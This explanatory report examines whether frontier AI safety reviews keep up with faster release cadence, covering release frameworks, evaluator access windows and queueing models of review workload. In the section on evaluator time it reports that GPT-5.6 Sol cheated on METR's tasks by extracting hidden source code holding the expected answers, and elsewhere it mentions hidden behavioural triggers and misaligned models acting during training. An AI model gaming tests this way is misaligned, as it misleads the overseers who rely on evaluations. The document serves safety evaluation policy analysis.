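# Can safety review keep up as frontier AI models are released more often?

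## What has to happen before a frontier model is released?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google DeepMind's Gemini. Before releasing a frontier model, the company puts it through a safety review. Staff test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving users or taking risky actions without asking. Named people then decide whether to release it and under what safeguards, a decision called the sign-off. Companies now release models far more often than they used to, but the people, tests and computing power for each review remain limited. How serious this problem is depends on which parts of a review take time and which can start early.

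AI companies wrote most of the rules themselves. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine of the twelve define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risks and need stronger protection. A nearly identical group of nine sets out conditions for holding back a release. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but each company still sets its own thresholds and can change them.

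### Claude Opus 4.6, from first tests to sign-off

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, describes how the company reached its release decision. A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards, and this one is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic's framework at the time sorted protections into AI Safety Levels. Reviewers had to decide whether the model could be released under level 3 or had crossed a threshold that required more protection. One such threshold was the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Another was the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state's chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons programme.

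Anthropic began testing the model while it was still in training, using saved copies known as snapshots. Several had been through broad safety training. Others were "helpful-only" snapshots, without safeguards or harmlessness training, which Anthropic tested because a refusal can hide whether a model is able to answer a dangerous question. It tested the release candidate last. Some snapshots did best on weapons questions and others on hacking or autonomous work, so Anthropic used the highest score from any snapshot in its final assessment.

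Much of the capability testing, then, can happen before the final model exists. Tests of behaviour are harder to run early because the last rounds of training can change how a model acts. Anthropic ran most of its behavioural tests on the final snapshot.

Three specialist teams (biology, cyber and a new one called Takeoff Intel) turned the results into a Capabilities Report. The Alignment Stress Testing team then reviewed and criticised it. Anthropic calls this review independent, but the reviewers are independent only of the report's writers, not of the company. Writers and reviewers can both start on early results, but neither can finish until the last scores are in. The reviewers commented along the way and responded again when Takeoff Intel issued a final version at the end.

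External evaluators, which are private or government organisations outside the company, also tested Opus 4.6. They included the UK AI Security Institute, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and two private firms, Apollo Research and Andon Labs. They supplied evidence but had no vote on the release. External evaluators can also start testing on a snapshot, if the company gives them one.

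The decision was up to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the framework. They concluded that Opus 4.6 crossed neither threshold and released it under level 3. The model had roughly reached the benchmark results that Anthropic had used to rule out that a model had crossed the research threshold, so the finding rested mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees.

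If a company shortens the time between the final snapshot and the launch, most of the capability testing is unaffected because it has already happened. The company has less time for the behavioural tests, the critique of the finished report and the release decision.

### What Anthropic has changed since

Within weeks of that release, Anthropic replaced the framework with version 3.0, dated 24 February, which its public version log describes as a comprehensive rewrite (Anthropic, 2026). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer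 promises to follow the industry recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if one careful developer stops, the least careful ones set the pace.

The approval process also changed. Anthropic now publishes a periodic risk report on all its models together, and it reviews a new model by assessing how far that model changes the latest report. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June, subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. The chief executive and the officer both approve the risk reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects board members, are told of that approval afterwards. They have to approve a report themselves only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already pose.

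Internal criticism is still part of the procedure, but the July framework does not assign it to a particular team. This seems like a small loss, because a standing team whose job is to find fault is harder to skip than a general request for comments.

Two further changes affect reviewers' workload. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, allows reviewers to skip the most laborious studies for models that do not advance the frontier, on the grounds that the results would be unlikely to change the assessment. Since June, Anthropic has also offered its strongest model in two versions, most recently those announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is available to everyone and has strict safeguards on biology and hacking, while Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted organisations.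 Reviewers therefore have to decide who gets which version and test the safeguards as well as the model.

### Who tests, who advises and who decides

The table compares Anthropic's version 3.4 with version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

| Company | Who tests | Who advises | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
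| Anthropic | In-house specialists; external evaluators | Colleagues who comment on the specialists' findings | The Responsible Scaling Officer for a new model; the officer and the chief executive for risk reports |
| OpenAI | In-house teams; external evaluators | The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates; a board committee can review the decision |
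| Google DeepMind | In-house teams; external evaluators | The staff who write the safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable | A corporate governance body |

OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models). The *Financial Times* had reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to an update in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

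The framework stayed in use. Its two main thresholds are High, which requires adequate safeguards before a model is released, and Critical, which requires them during development as well. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to Astra, for cybersecurity. An earlier assessment had found only that Astra might reach that level, so OpenAI ran further tests to settle the question.

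A Critical rating moves review earlier, to the months when a company uses a model only internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a similar approach. Staff contain a model in isolated environments during research, test its alignment and watch it closely once employees use it, and add protection against misuse for the public release. OpenAI has also started to bring outside assessors on site. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published two days earlier, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

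Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all make the final release decision internally. At Anthropic and OpenAI, an identifiable officer or executive decides. Google DeepMind's framework gives the decision to a committee, which spreads responsibility and makes it harder for outsiders to tell who decided, but may also make it harder for one person under commercial pressure to approve a model without enough scrutiny.

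### Machine time, expert time and judgement

A review needs several resources, and some run short sooner than others. Automated tests need mostly computing power. For Opus 4.6, AI systems conducted behavioural audits covering thousands of transcripts, and a company can repeat such tests on every snapshot. Even automated tests often rely on earlier human work. One test of the Mythos models, a challenge in modelling and designing RNA sequences, compares the model's results with those of 57 skilled people whom the firm Dyno Therapeutics has tested since 2018. Those human results can be reused for every later model, at least until the test becomes too easy and somebody has to build a harder one.

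Other evidence needs fresh human work for each model. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of a model and rate what they obtain. In an uplift trial, people attempt a task with the model so that researchers can measure how much better they do than they would without it. For Mythos 5, Anthropic recruited five teams of three for a biological scenario, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models. Ten chemists took part in another trial, seven with the model and three with only the internet. A further exercise paired six biologists with six language-model experts for 16 hours to defend a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. That took 192 hours of participants' time, not counting the independent graders' work.

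The crop exercise produced the strongest evidence of any single test that Mythos 5 might substitute for rare expertise. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant-disease specialist, but six teams is a very small sample. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise on Mythos 5.1 with five teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead, though the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. The small panel of chemistry experts who red-teamed Mythos 5.1 also disagreed. Two rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it zero.

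Anthropic starts this work before the final model is ready. Participants in the Mythos 5 trials mostly used an earlier helpful-only snapshot. The company expected the snapshot's risk-relevant abilities to be broadly similar to the final version's, but did not directly compare the two. Starting early saves time but relies on that assumption, which is probably fair when little changes late in training.

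Someone then has to interpret the evidence. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models and added safeguards anyway. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that such assessments come down to "vibes", because the numbers rise with every model and nobody has stated what number would trigger the threshold. Mowshowitz still agreed with the biology decision and thinks most such decisions turn out well, but disputes the card's conclusion on automated AI research.

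A clearer trigger would help, but someone would still have to judge how much risk to accept for how much benefit, which no test can measure. An AI system can draft the report, and more experts can make the trial larger, but the person who signs off has to understand the case well enough to refuse.

### Ethics boards and application queues

Institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees that must approve research on human subjects before it starts, have had to ration expert review for decades. Their problem resembles an AI lab's. A small number of qualified people receive many proposals that differ widely in risk, and they must choose which deserve a full discussion and which need only a quick look from one experienced member. US federal rules require an IRB to have at least five members, including one nonscientist and one person with no other tie to the institution. The board can approve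 a study, demand changes or turn it down, and the institution's managers cannot overrule a refusal.

An application queue forms when companies need an agency's permission and file applications faster than its staff can decide them. For example, a drug maker sends its trial data to the US Food and Drug Administration and cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it. Many agencies have a review clock, a period within which they have promised or are required to decide, and publish how long applicants wait. These records show what happens when applications increase but staff numbers do not, and how deadlines affect the quality of decisions. AI companies have no comparable record.

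The biggest limit of these comparisons is that a lab reviews its own product. Many IRBs also belong to the institution whose research they review, but members may not review a study in which they have a stake. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive, who answers for revenue, also holds or shares the power to approve a release. Anthropic bars its external reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, but it requires outside review only in some circumstances, and the reviewers comment on a risk report rather than approve the release.

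A lab also sets its own release date. A product in an agency's queue has to wait for the reviewer, but a lab can choose the date first and fit the review window, the time between a reviewer's first access and the release, into the time left. The date can also affect the safeguards. Anthropic writes that it put the robustness and coverage of Fable 5's misuse filters ahead of their precision "in order to launch Fable more quickly". In this case, the rush led to stricter filters, which made things worse for users with harmless requests. A company could just as easily save time on testing.

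When an agency is short of reviewers, applicants wait longer, and anyone can measure the delay. A lab short of reviewers can delay the model or launch it on time with fewer trials and a more rushed critique. Outsiders would notice a delay, but they would notice the reduced review only if they knew what the lab would have tested with another month.

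## How often do models come out, and how long do reviewers get?

Companies announce their releases, so anyone can measure release cadence, the number of days between one model and the next. Review windows are harder to measure because companies and evaluators publish them for only some models.

Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 67 flagship releases by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot between March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and mid-July 2026. On average, one of these companies released a flagship model every 38 days in 2023, every 29 days in 2024 and every 14 days in 2025. In the first half of 2026, they released 23, about one every 8 days, which is nearly as many as the 24 in all of 2025.

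Part of that rise comes from more companies releasing frontier models, which doesn't affect a review team inside any one company. Segreto therefore also measured the average gap between releases at each company. Anthropic's fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in early 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35 over the same periods. Both companies were releasing models three or four times as often in early 2026 as in 2024. Meta had released no frontier language model since April 2025. The industry-wide figure matters more to external evaluators, because the same few organisations test models from several companies.

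A stricter definition of a release roughly doubles the gaps between them. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) leaves out minor updates and counts six releases from Anthropic in the year to June 2026 (one every 61 days), five from OpenAI (one every 73 days) and four from Google. On this count, Anthropic's yearly rate still roughly tripled and OpenAI's more than doubled. Google's releases slowed down in 2026 according to Segreto but sped up that spring according to SwiftAlerts. With so few releases a year, one or two borderline cases can reverse the result.

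Some of the acceleration also comes from companies releasing their progress in smaller pieces. Segreto notes that they stopped saving improvements for one big annual launch, a change they can make only once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects for the way more frequent releases make progress look faster than it is. If a company splits one large step into three small ones, it needs three sign-offs instead of one, but the total new capability to review stays the same.

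### A year of Claude releases

The table shows Anthropic's flagship releases since Opus 4.5. It leaves out the cheaper Sonnet models and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April.

| Model | Release date | Days since the previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | – |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
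| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 45 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 39 |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 69 (Opus 5.5 came out in between) |

The first four gaps between releases average 49 days, and the last four average 38 if Opus 5.5 counts as a separate release. So the pace picked up in the spring and then stayed roughly level, which doesn't fit a pattern of gaps halving every year.

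Anthropic released Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 only 12 days apart, but its review of Fable 5 took longer than that, so the two reviews must have overlapped. Part of the Opus 4.8 review was also light. Anthropic had already judged that Mythos Preview, a more capable model, fell short of the threshold for automating AI research, and it applied the same conclusion to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was more capable than any earlier model, so reviewers had to assess it directly.

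For the most laborious parts of a review, then, the relevant interval is the time between one strongest Anthropic model and the next. Those models were Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview (7 April), Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. They came out 73, 61, 63, 84 and 69 days apart, an average of 70, with no sign of acceleration over the year. Leaving Opus 5 off this list is debatable because it scored slightly above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's own capability index, though the difference was well within the margin of error.

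Tech Jack Solutions' *Claude Model Lineage 2026* (2026) instead counts every release, including a Sonnet model and Mythos Preview. That gives seven releases between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5, or one every 33 days. All of these figures are correct. Every release needs behavioural tests and a sign-off, so the people who do that work face the faster pace, while experts who run weapons trials face something closer to the slower one.

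A single release can have more than one date. The US government cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for release on 26 June 2026, but the public could not use it until 9 July, according to Forkast. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and then went offline for 19 days because the US Commerce Department restricted access to it (Roo, 2026). In cases like these, a review window measured up to the release date can be off by two weeks.

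### How long external evaluators get

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the review windows that companies and evaluators had published up to GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 did much of the searching and miclchen spot-checked the results, but most entries quote a system card or an evaluator's own report. The table below uses those entries and adds two models released since June. SecureBio tests models for biological risks.

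| Model | Evaluator | Published review window |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier snapshot |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, with access from four weeks before release |
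| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not published |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |
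| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | No access before release |

The last row shows a lack of early access, which is a different problem from a short window. Anthropic had given the UK institute early access to its previous models, and IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time it did not. Neither side had said by 10 September whether the institute would get the model later, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Even if the institute did get it, Anthropic could no longer use the results to change the safeguards before launch. Later in September, Anthropic declined to submit a second model and OpenAI was considering doing the same, according to press reports summarised by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold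 new AI models*. None of these reports suggests that a lack of time was the reason.

### Why a week of access is less than a week of work

Many of these figures are in calendar days. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from Thursday 2 April to Thursday 9 April, which is eight calendar days but six working days. The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since 15 working days is three weeks.

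Evaluators also have to finish before the review period ends if their findings are to affect the release. METR got its first snapshot of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the launch. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had ten days between first access and preliminary findings.

The snapshot may also change during the review. Apollo Research received one version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another two days later. An early snapshot can be much weaker than the released model, as it was with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI explains that some people thought the model's hacking abilities were close to GPT-5.5's because they had seen results from an early version. The version that partners received in April was far stronger. Tests of an early snapshot can therefore understate the danger, even if the evaluator uses the review time well.

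Companies also limit how much evaluators can use the model. Testers interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) said they often share a single connection to the model with other testers. The company caps the number of requests, and testers soon reach the cap. Suppose a set of tests needs 60,000 requests and a team can make 6,000 a day. The tests take ten days however many people are on the team, and if somebody finds a bug on the eighth day, there is no time to start again.

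Difficult tests are also becoming more expensive. They use more computing power, and the material for them can be hard to get. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark from serious, unpublished vulnerabilities. Canal would have to buy these on a market where governments also bid. Each costs $50,000 to $100,000, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. More money or earlier preparation would help with this, but more days of access would not.

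It is also hard to know how typical the published windows are. miclchen warns that many models had outside testing of undisclosed length. Nearly all the known cases involve OpenAI or Anthropic, and about half involve METR. The only Google model on the list is Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, which testers had for "a number of weeks".

The gaps in the record could bias it in either direction. Evaluators have a reason to mention short windows, which explain why their results are uncertain, while companies have a reason to publicise long ones. Evaluators also depend on companies for access, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that they therefore have to stay on good terms with them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. METR (2026) says that both sides understood this as a check for confidential information and that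 METR changed none of its conclusions as a result. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information.

### What evaluators can do with more time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares short and long evaluation windows. In one to three weeks, evaluators can try standard prompts and attacks and run existing benchmarks, which is enough to find obvious weaknesses and get a rough idea of what the model can do. They usually don't have time to design new tests, adapt old ones to the model, build the software it needs to work through long tasks, or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. A longer window allows all of this, which reduces the risk of missing a dangerous ability or reporting one that isn't there.

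Reviewers need to repeat a test many times to measure a model's success rate precisely. The UK institute gave Mythos 5 ten attempts at breaking into a simulated company network, and it succeeded in six, the same as Mythos Preview. Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%, so the two models could still differ a lot. With 60 successes in 100 attempts, the range would narrow to roughly 50% to 70%, but running 100 attempts takes ten times as long under a fixed cap on requests.

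The same tests also show how much preparing in advance helps an evaluator. The institute had already built its simulated networks, including a new one with basic defences that no model had completed, so it could test early snapshots on them as soon as it got access. By contrast, METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Mythos 5 and still could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It said it needed more difficult tasks ready to use, and that a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

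METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR concluded that none of these was a robust measurement. It did not blame a lack of time, but a short review leaves out work like fixing the loopholes and running the tasks again.

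Charnock and colleagues note that a longer window requires company staff to support the evaluators for longer and may delay the release. If the company avoids the delay by giving access earlier, the evaluators get a less finished model. The paper assumes that evaluators have the same number of people throughout, so a longer window means more hours of expert work. An evaluator with three other models waiting may not be able to supply those hours.

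Better access can make up for some of the lost time. If a company shows evaluators the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, they can estimate how often it would give a certain answer without asking hundreds of times. Information from the company also helps. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on what Anthropic gave it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only three tests of its own in its ten working days of access. This is an efficient way to reach a reasonable conclusion, but the assessment is less independent because most of the evidence comes from the company. Charnock and colleagues add that some things, such as a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, are very hard to find without access to its internals.

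Time also matters for a company's own reviewers, even though they have access from the start. Some of their evidence comes from watching employees use the model, and it builds up only over weeks. Anthropic wrote that its evidence on the alignment of Mythos 5.1 was somewhat weaker than its evidence on Mythos 5, because staff had used the newer model less. It did not think this changed the overall conclusion.

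### Have review windows become shorter?

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. OpenAI replied that it was still putting safety first, using automated tools and testing nearly final models. Fifteen months later, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

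The published testing windows support part of this, since they shrank a lot between the first GPT-4 models and late 2024. OpenAI started recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4, and testers had versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. By September, METR had six days with o1-preview. GPT-4 is a generous baseline, though, because it was a single model released when OpenAI put out a new flagship only every few years.

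Review windows have since varied without a steady trend. METR, the reviewer that appears most often, had about a week in February 2025, two to three weeks that April, three weeks in August, two in November and two for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The UK institute's record with Anthropic looks worse. It had eight days for Opus 4.5, three working days for Opus 4.6 and no early access to Mythos 5.1, although it did extensive work on Mythos 5 in between. Almost all of these windows are shorter than the 20 working days that the European Union's code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations.

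The testers who spoke to Axios may well have had worse experiences than METR, which is better known than most evaluators and may get better terms. Their complaint could also be true even if the number of days has stayed the same. Evaluators can learn less in a two-week window in 2026 than they could in 2025, because easy tests no longer distinguish between strong models and harder tests take longer to build and run. And if companies release models twice as often, an evaluator that wants to test all of them has half as much time between windows to build those tests.

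## What does a faster stream of releases do to a review team of fixed size?

If releases come twice as often, a review team has twice as much to do, but models may wait far more than twice as long. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why. The arrival rate is the number of models that reach the team in a given period, and the service time is how long the team takes to review one. Their product is the utilisation, the share of the team's available time that reviews require.

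A hypothetical team reviews one model at a time and needs 28 days for each. If a new model arrives every 42 days, the team is busy for 28 of them, a utilisation of 67%. That leaves 14 spare days between models.

### Little's law

Under Little's law, the average number of items in a system (L) equals their arrival rate (λ) multiplied by the average time each one stays (W), or L = λW. If 100 customers enter a supermarket every hour and each stays for half an hour, the shop holds 50 customers on average. Little (2011) explains in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* that this works because both averages come from the same total, the minutes all customers spend in the shop.

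The law holds regardless of the order in which items are handled, even if they arrive in bursts. Anyone who knows two of the quantities can calculate the third. If the hypothetical team had an average of two models in its care, and one arrived every 42 days, each model spent an average of 84 days with the team. Review took 28 of those days, and the model spent the other 56 waiting.

Little's law describes what has already happened, though. To predict the wait, the team also needs to know how irregular its work is.

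### Why waiting times rise so steeply

Suppose one review overruns by 14 days. With a release every 42 days, the team has enough spare time to start the next review on schedule. With a release every 31 days, the team has only three spare days per model, so the next four reviews start 11, 8, 5 and 2 days late. A second overrun in those months would add to the backlog.

The mathematician John Kingman published an approximation for the average wait in 1961:

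average wait ≈ u / (1 − u) × (a² + s²) / 2 × T

Here u is the utilisation, T is the average service time, and a and s are the coefficients of variation of the gaps between arrivals and of the service times. A coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the average, so 0 means perfect regularity. In a worked example from WDI Publishing, which produces business-school teaching material, the coefficients are 1 for arrivals and 0.71 for service, so the middle term is 0.75. At 83% utilisation, the average wait is more than three and a half times the average service time.

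The table applies the formula to the invented team. The middle term is 1 for high variability and 0.25 for low variability. The last column follows from Little's law.

| One release every | Utilisation | Average wait, high variability | Average wait, low variability | Models waiting or under review, high variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 days | 38% | 17 days | 4 days | 0.6 |
| 42 days | 67% | 56 days | 14 days | 2 |
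| 31 days | 90% | 261 days | 65 days | 9.3 |
| 12 days | 233% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Shortening the gap between releases from 73 days to 42 roughly triples the wait for review. Shortening it from 42 days to 31, a much smaller change, multiplies the wait by almost five. At one release every 12 days, the formula no longer applies because the work needs 2.3 teams of this size. In a year, about 30 models would arrive and the team would finish 13.

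Waits also vary widely around these averages. According to lecture notes from the Technion, an Israeli university, the share of arrivals that don't wait is roughly 1 − u. At 67% utilisation and high variability, review would start immediately for a third of the models, and the rest would wait 84 days on average.

The figure of 261 days is too pessimistic for a real lab. It is a long-run average that a queue this close to capacity takes years to reach. Releases are also fairly regular. The gaps between Anthropic's flagship releases from November 2025 to September 2026 had a coefficient of variation just under 0.5. If review times vary about as much, the low-variability column gives a better estimate. Even in that column, when releases come 31 days apart, the wait is more than twice as long as the review.

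### When the launch date is fixed

A company with a fixed launch date is unlikely to let a finished model wait 65 days for its reviewers, so it will probably cut back the review instead.

Organisations usually cope with irregular demand by keeping spare staff, holding stock or making customers wait. *Operations Systems with Discretionary Task Completion*, a mathematical study of one- and two-worker teams, adds a fourth option, lowering quality, for work in which people judge for themselves when a task is finished. In the same model, adding staff can even make a queue longer, presumably because people with more time go deeper into each task. That may be good for safety, but it means that hiring more reviewers might not speed up sign-offs.

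Shortening reviews is tempting to a manager who looks only at delays. With a release every 31 days and high variability, cutting the review from 28 days to 21 reduces the average wait from 261 days to 44, but it also removes a quarter of the review work.

The team can drop some tests, run smaller versions of them or postpone them until after the launch. Postponing loses the least information, and the company can still tighten its safeguards if a late result is bad, although people will already have been using the model by then. But postponing doesn't reduce the workload. A team that moves seven days of testing to after the launch still has 28 days of work per model, and now has to fit seven of them around the next review. If the team never catches up, postponing the tests has the same effect as dropping them.

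Shorter reviews also cut some kinds of work more than others. Suppose 10 of the 28 days go to work the team can't skip, such as writing the report and running the tests that the safety framework requires. That leaves 18 days for optional testing. If launches are 12 days apart, only two days are left. The team keeps 43% of its review time but only 11% of its time for optional testing, which probably includes the open-ended probing most likely to find an unexpected problem.

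Shorter reviews can then become normal. *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, a study of service industries, proposes that the nature of service work and common management practices push providers towards lower standards, often in a vicious cycle. Safety review seems at least as prone to this, because most launches would go well even after a poor review. When a launch goes well after a shortened review, that looks like proof that the longer review was unnecessary.

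### Several reviews at once

Kingman's formula assumes that the team finishes one model before it starts the next. When releases come close together, reviews overlap, as they did for Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Working on two models at once usually delays one of them without speeding up the other. If the invented team does two 28-day reviews in sequence, they finish on days 28 and 56, but if it switches between them every day, they finish on days 55 and 56.

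That calculation assumes that switching between tasks takes no time. The best evidence on how much it slows work comes from Italian courts. In *The Inefficiency of Worker Time Use*, Coviello, Ichino and Persico (2015) studied judges who all received the same workload and found that those who kept more trials open at once took longer to complete their cases. They estimated that 1% more juggling made cases in Milan's labour court last 2% longer.

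Critics in the Italian judiciary replied that judges couldn't work on fewer cases at once. In response, Bray, Coviello and colleagues (2016), in *Multitasking, Multiarmed Bandits, and the Italian Judiciary*, tested the idea at Rome's labour court of appeals. Judges there had been scheduling one hearing at a time, so after each hearing a case went to the back of the calendar and came up again about nine months later. By then the judge had seen some 500 other cases and had to spend much of the hearing rereading notes. Six judges agreed to schedule, at the start of each case, all the hearings it was likely to need, about six weeks apart.

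Bray and colleagues followed the six judges for three years and compared them with 44 others. The six judges' cases became 111 days (12%) shorter, and they completed 11% more cases per day. Parties also appealed their rulings to the supreme court 3.8% less often, which suggests that the faster decisions were no worse. Six is a small group, though, and because these judges had agreed to the change, they may have been keener than their colleagues to make it work.

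A lab's reviewers work on two or three models at a time rather than hundreds, so they will forget much less between sessions. They can also reuse tests and background knowledge across related models. The court study is best read as evidence that switching between cases reduces efficiency, and its figures shouldn't be applied to AI labs.

Some overlap is useful. The Roman judges kept six weeks' worth of cases open because lawyers needed that long to prepare between hearings. Reviewers could likewise work on a second model while outside experts grade the results of a trial on the first. Overlap becomes a problem when reviewers have more reviews open than they need to fill such gaps. *Time Allocation and Task Juggling* (Coviello, Ichino and Persico, 2014) shows how this can happen even if nobody wants it. Each client lobbies the worker to put their project first, and the worker ends up starting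 all of them. Product teams with different launch dates could easily do the same to a safety team.

### Shared specialists and outdated tests

Treating the team as a single unit hides shortages of particular specialists. A lab's reviewers may have time to spare on average while its one virologist has none. Outside specialists are even harder to plan for, because several companies use them. The security testing lab Irregular works with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Demand for such firms is also growing. OpenAI and Anthropic are both expanding their work with outside evaluators, according to Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

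Suppose a specialist spends 10 days on each model and has three client companies that each release a model every 31 days. The specialist's utilisation is then 97%, but none of the companies could work this out from its own records. Each uses about a third of the specialist's time and might reasonably think there is plenty left.

Competition makes this worse by bunching releases together. If the invented team gets two models on the same day every 62 days, its utilisation is 90%, the same as with one model every 31 days. But one model in each pair has to wait 28 days for its review to start, even if every review takes exactly as long as planned. An evaluator with several clients faces this pattern when those clients race to launch.

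Reviewers also have work that doesn't belong to any one release, such as replacing tests that have become too easy. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's AI agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. If the invented team spends 60 days a year building tests, its utilisation with a release every 42 days rises from 67% to 83%. With a release every 31 days, reviews leave only 35 days a year, too few to build the tests. The team would probably keep using the old ones, because no launch that month depends on the new ones. Each later review would then reveal less.

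Reviews may also need to become longer. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) argues that more capable models have problems that are harder to find in a short period, such as those that appear when models work in large groups, on long tasks or with memory of earlier sessions. If the 28-day review grows to 35 days while releases stay 42 days apart, utilisation rises to 83% and, at high variability, the average wait rises from 56 days to 175.

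Some evaluators want outsiders to test models during training. According to Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, has argued that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, before any public release. Starting earlier would make a fixed launch date easier to meet, but it would not reduce the days of work per model, and testing several snapshots properly would increase them.

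### What a lab would have to record

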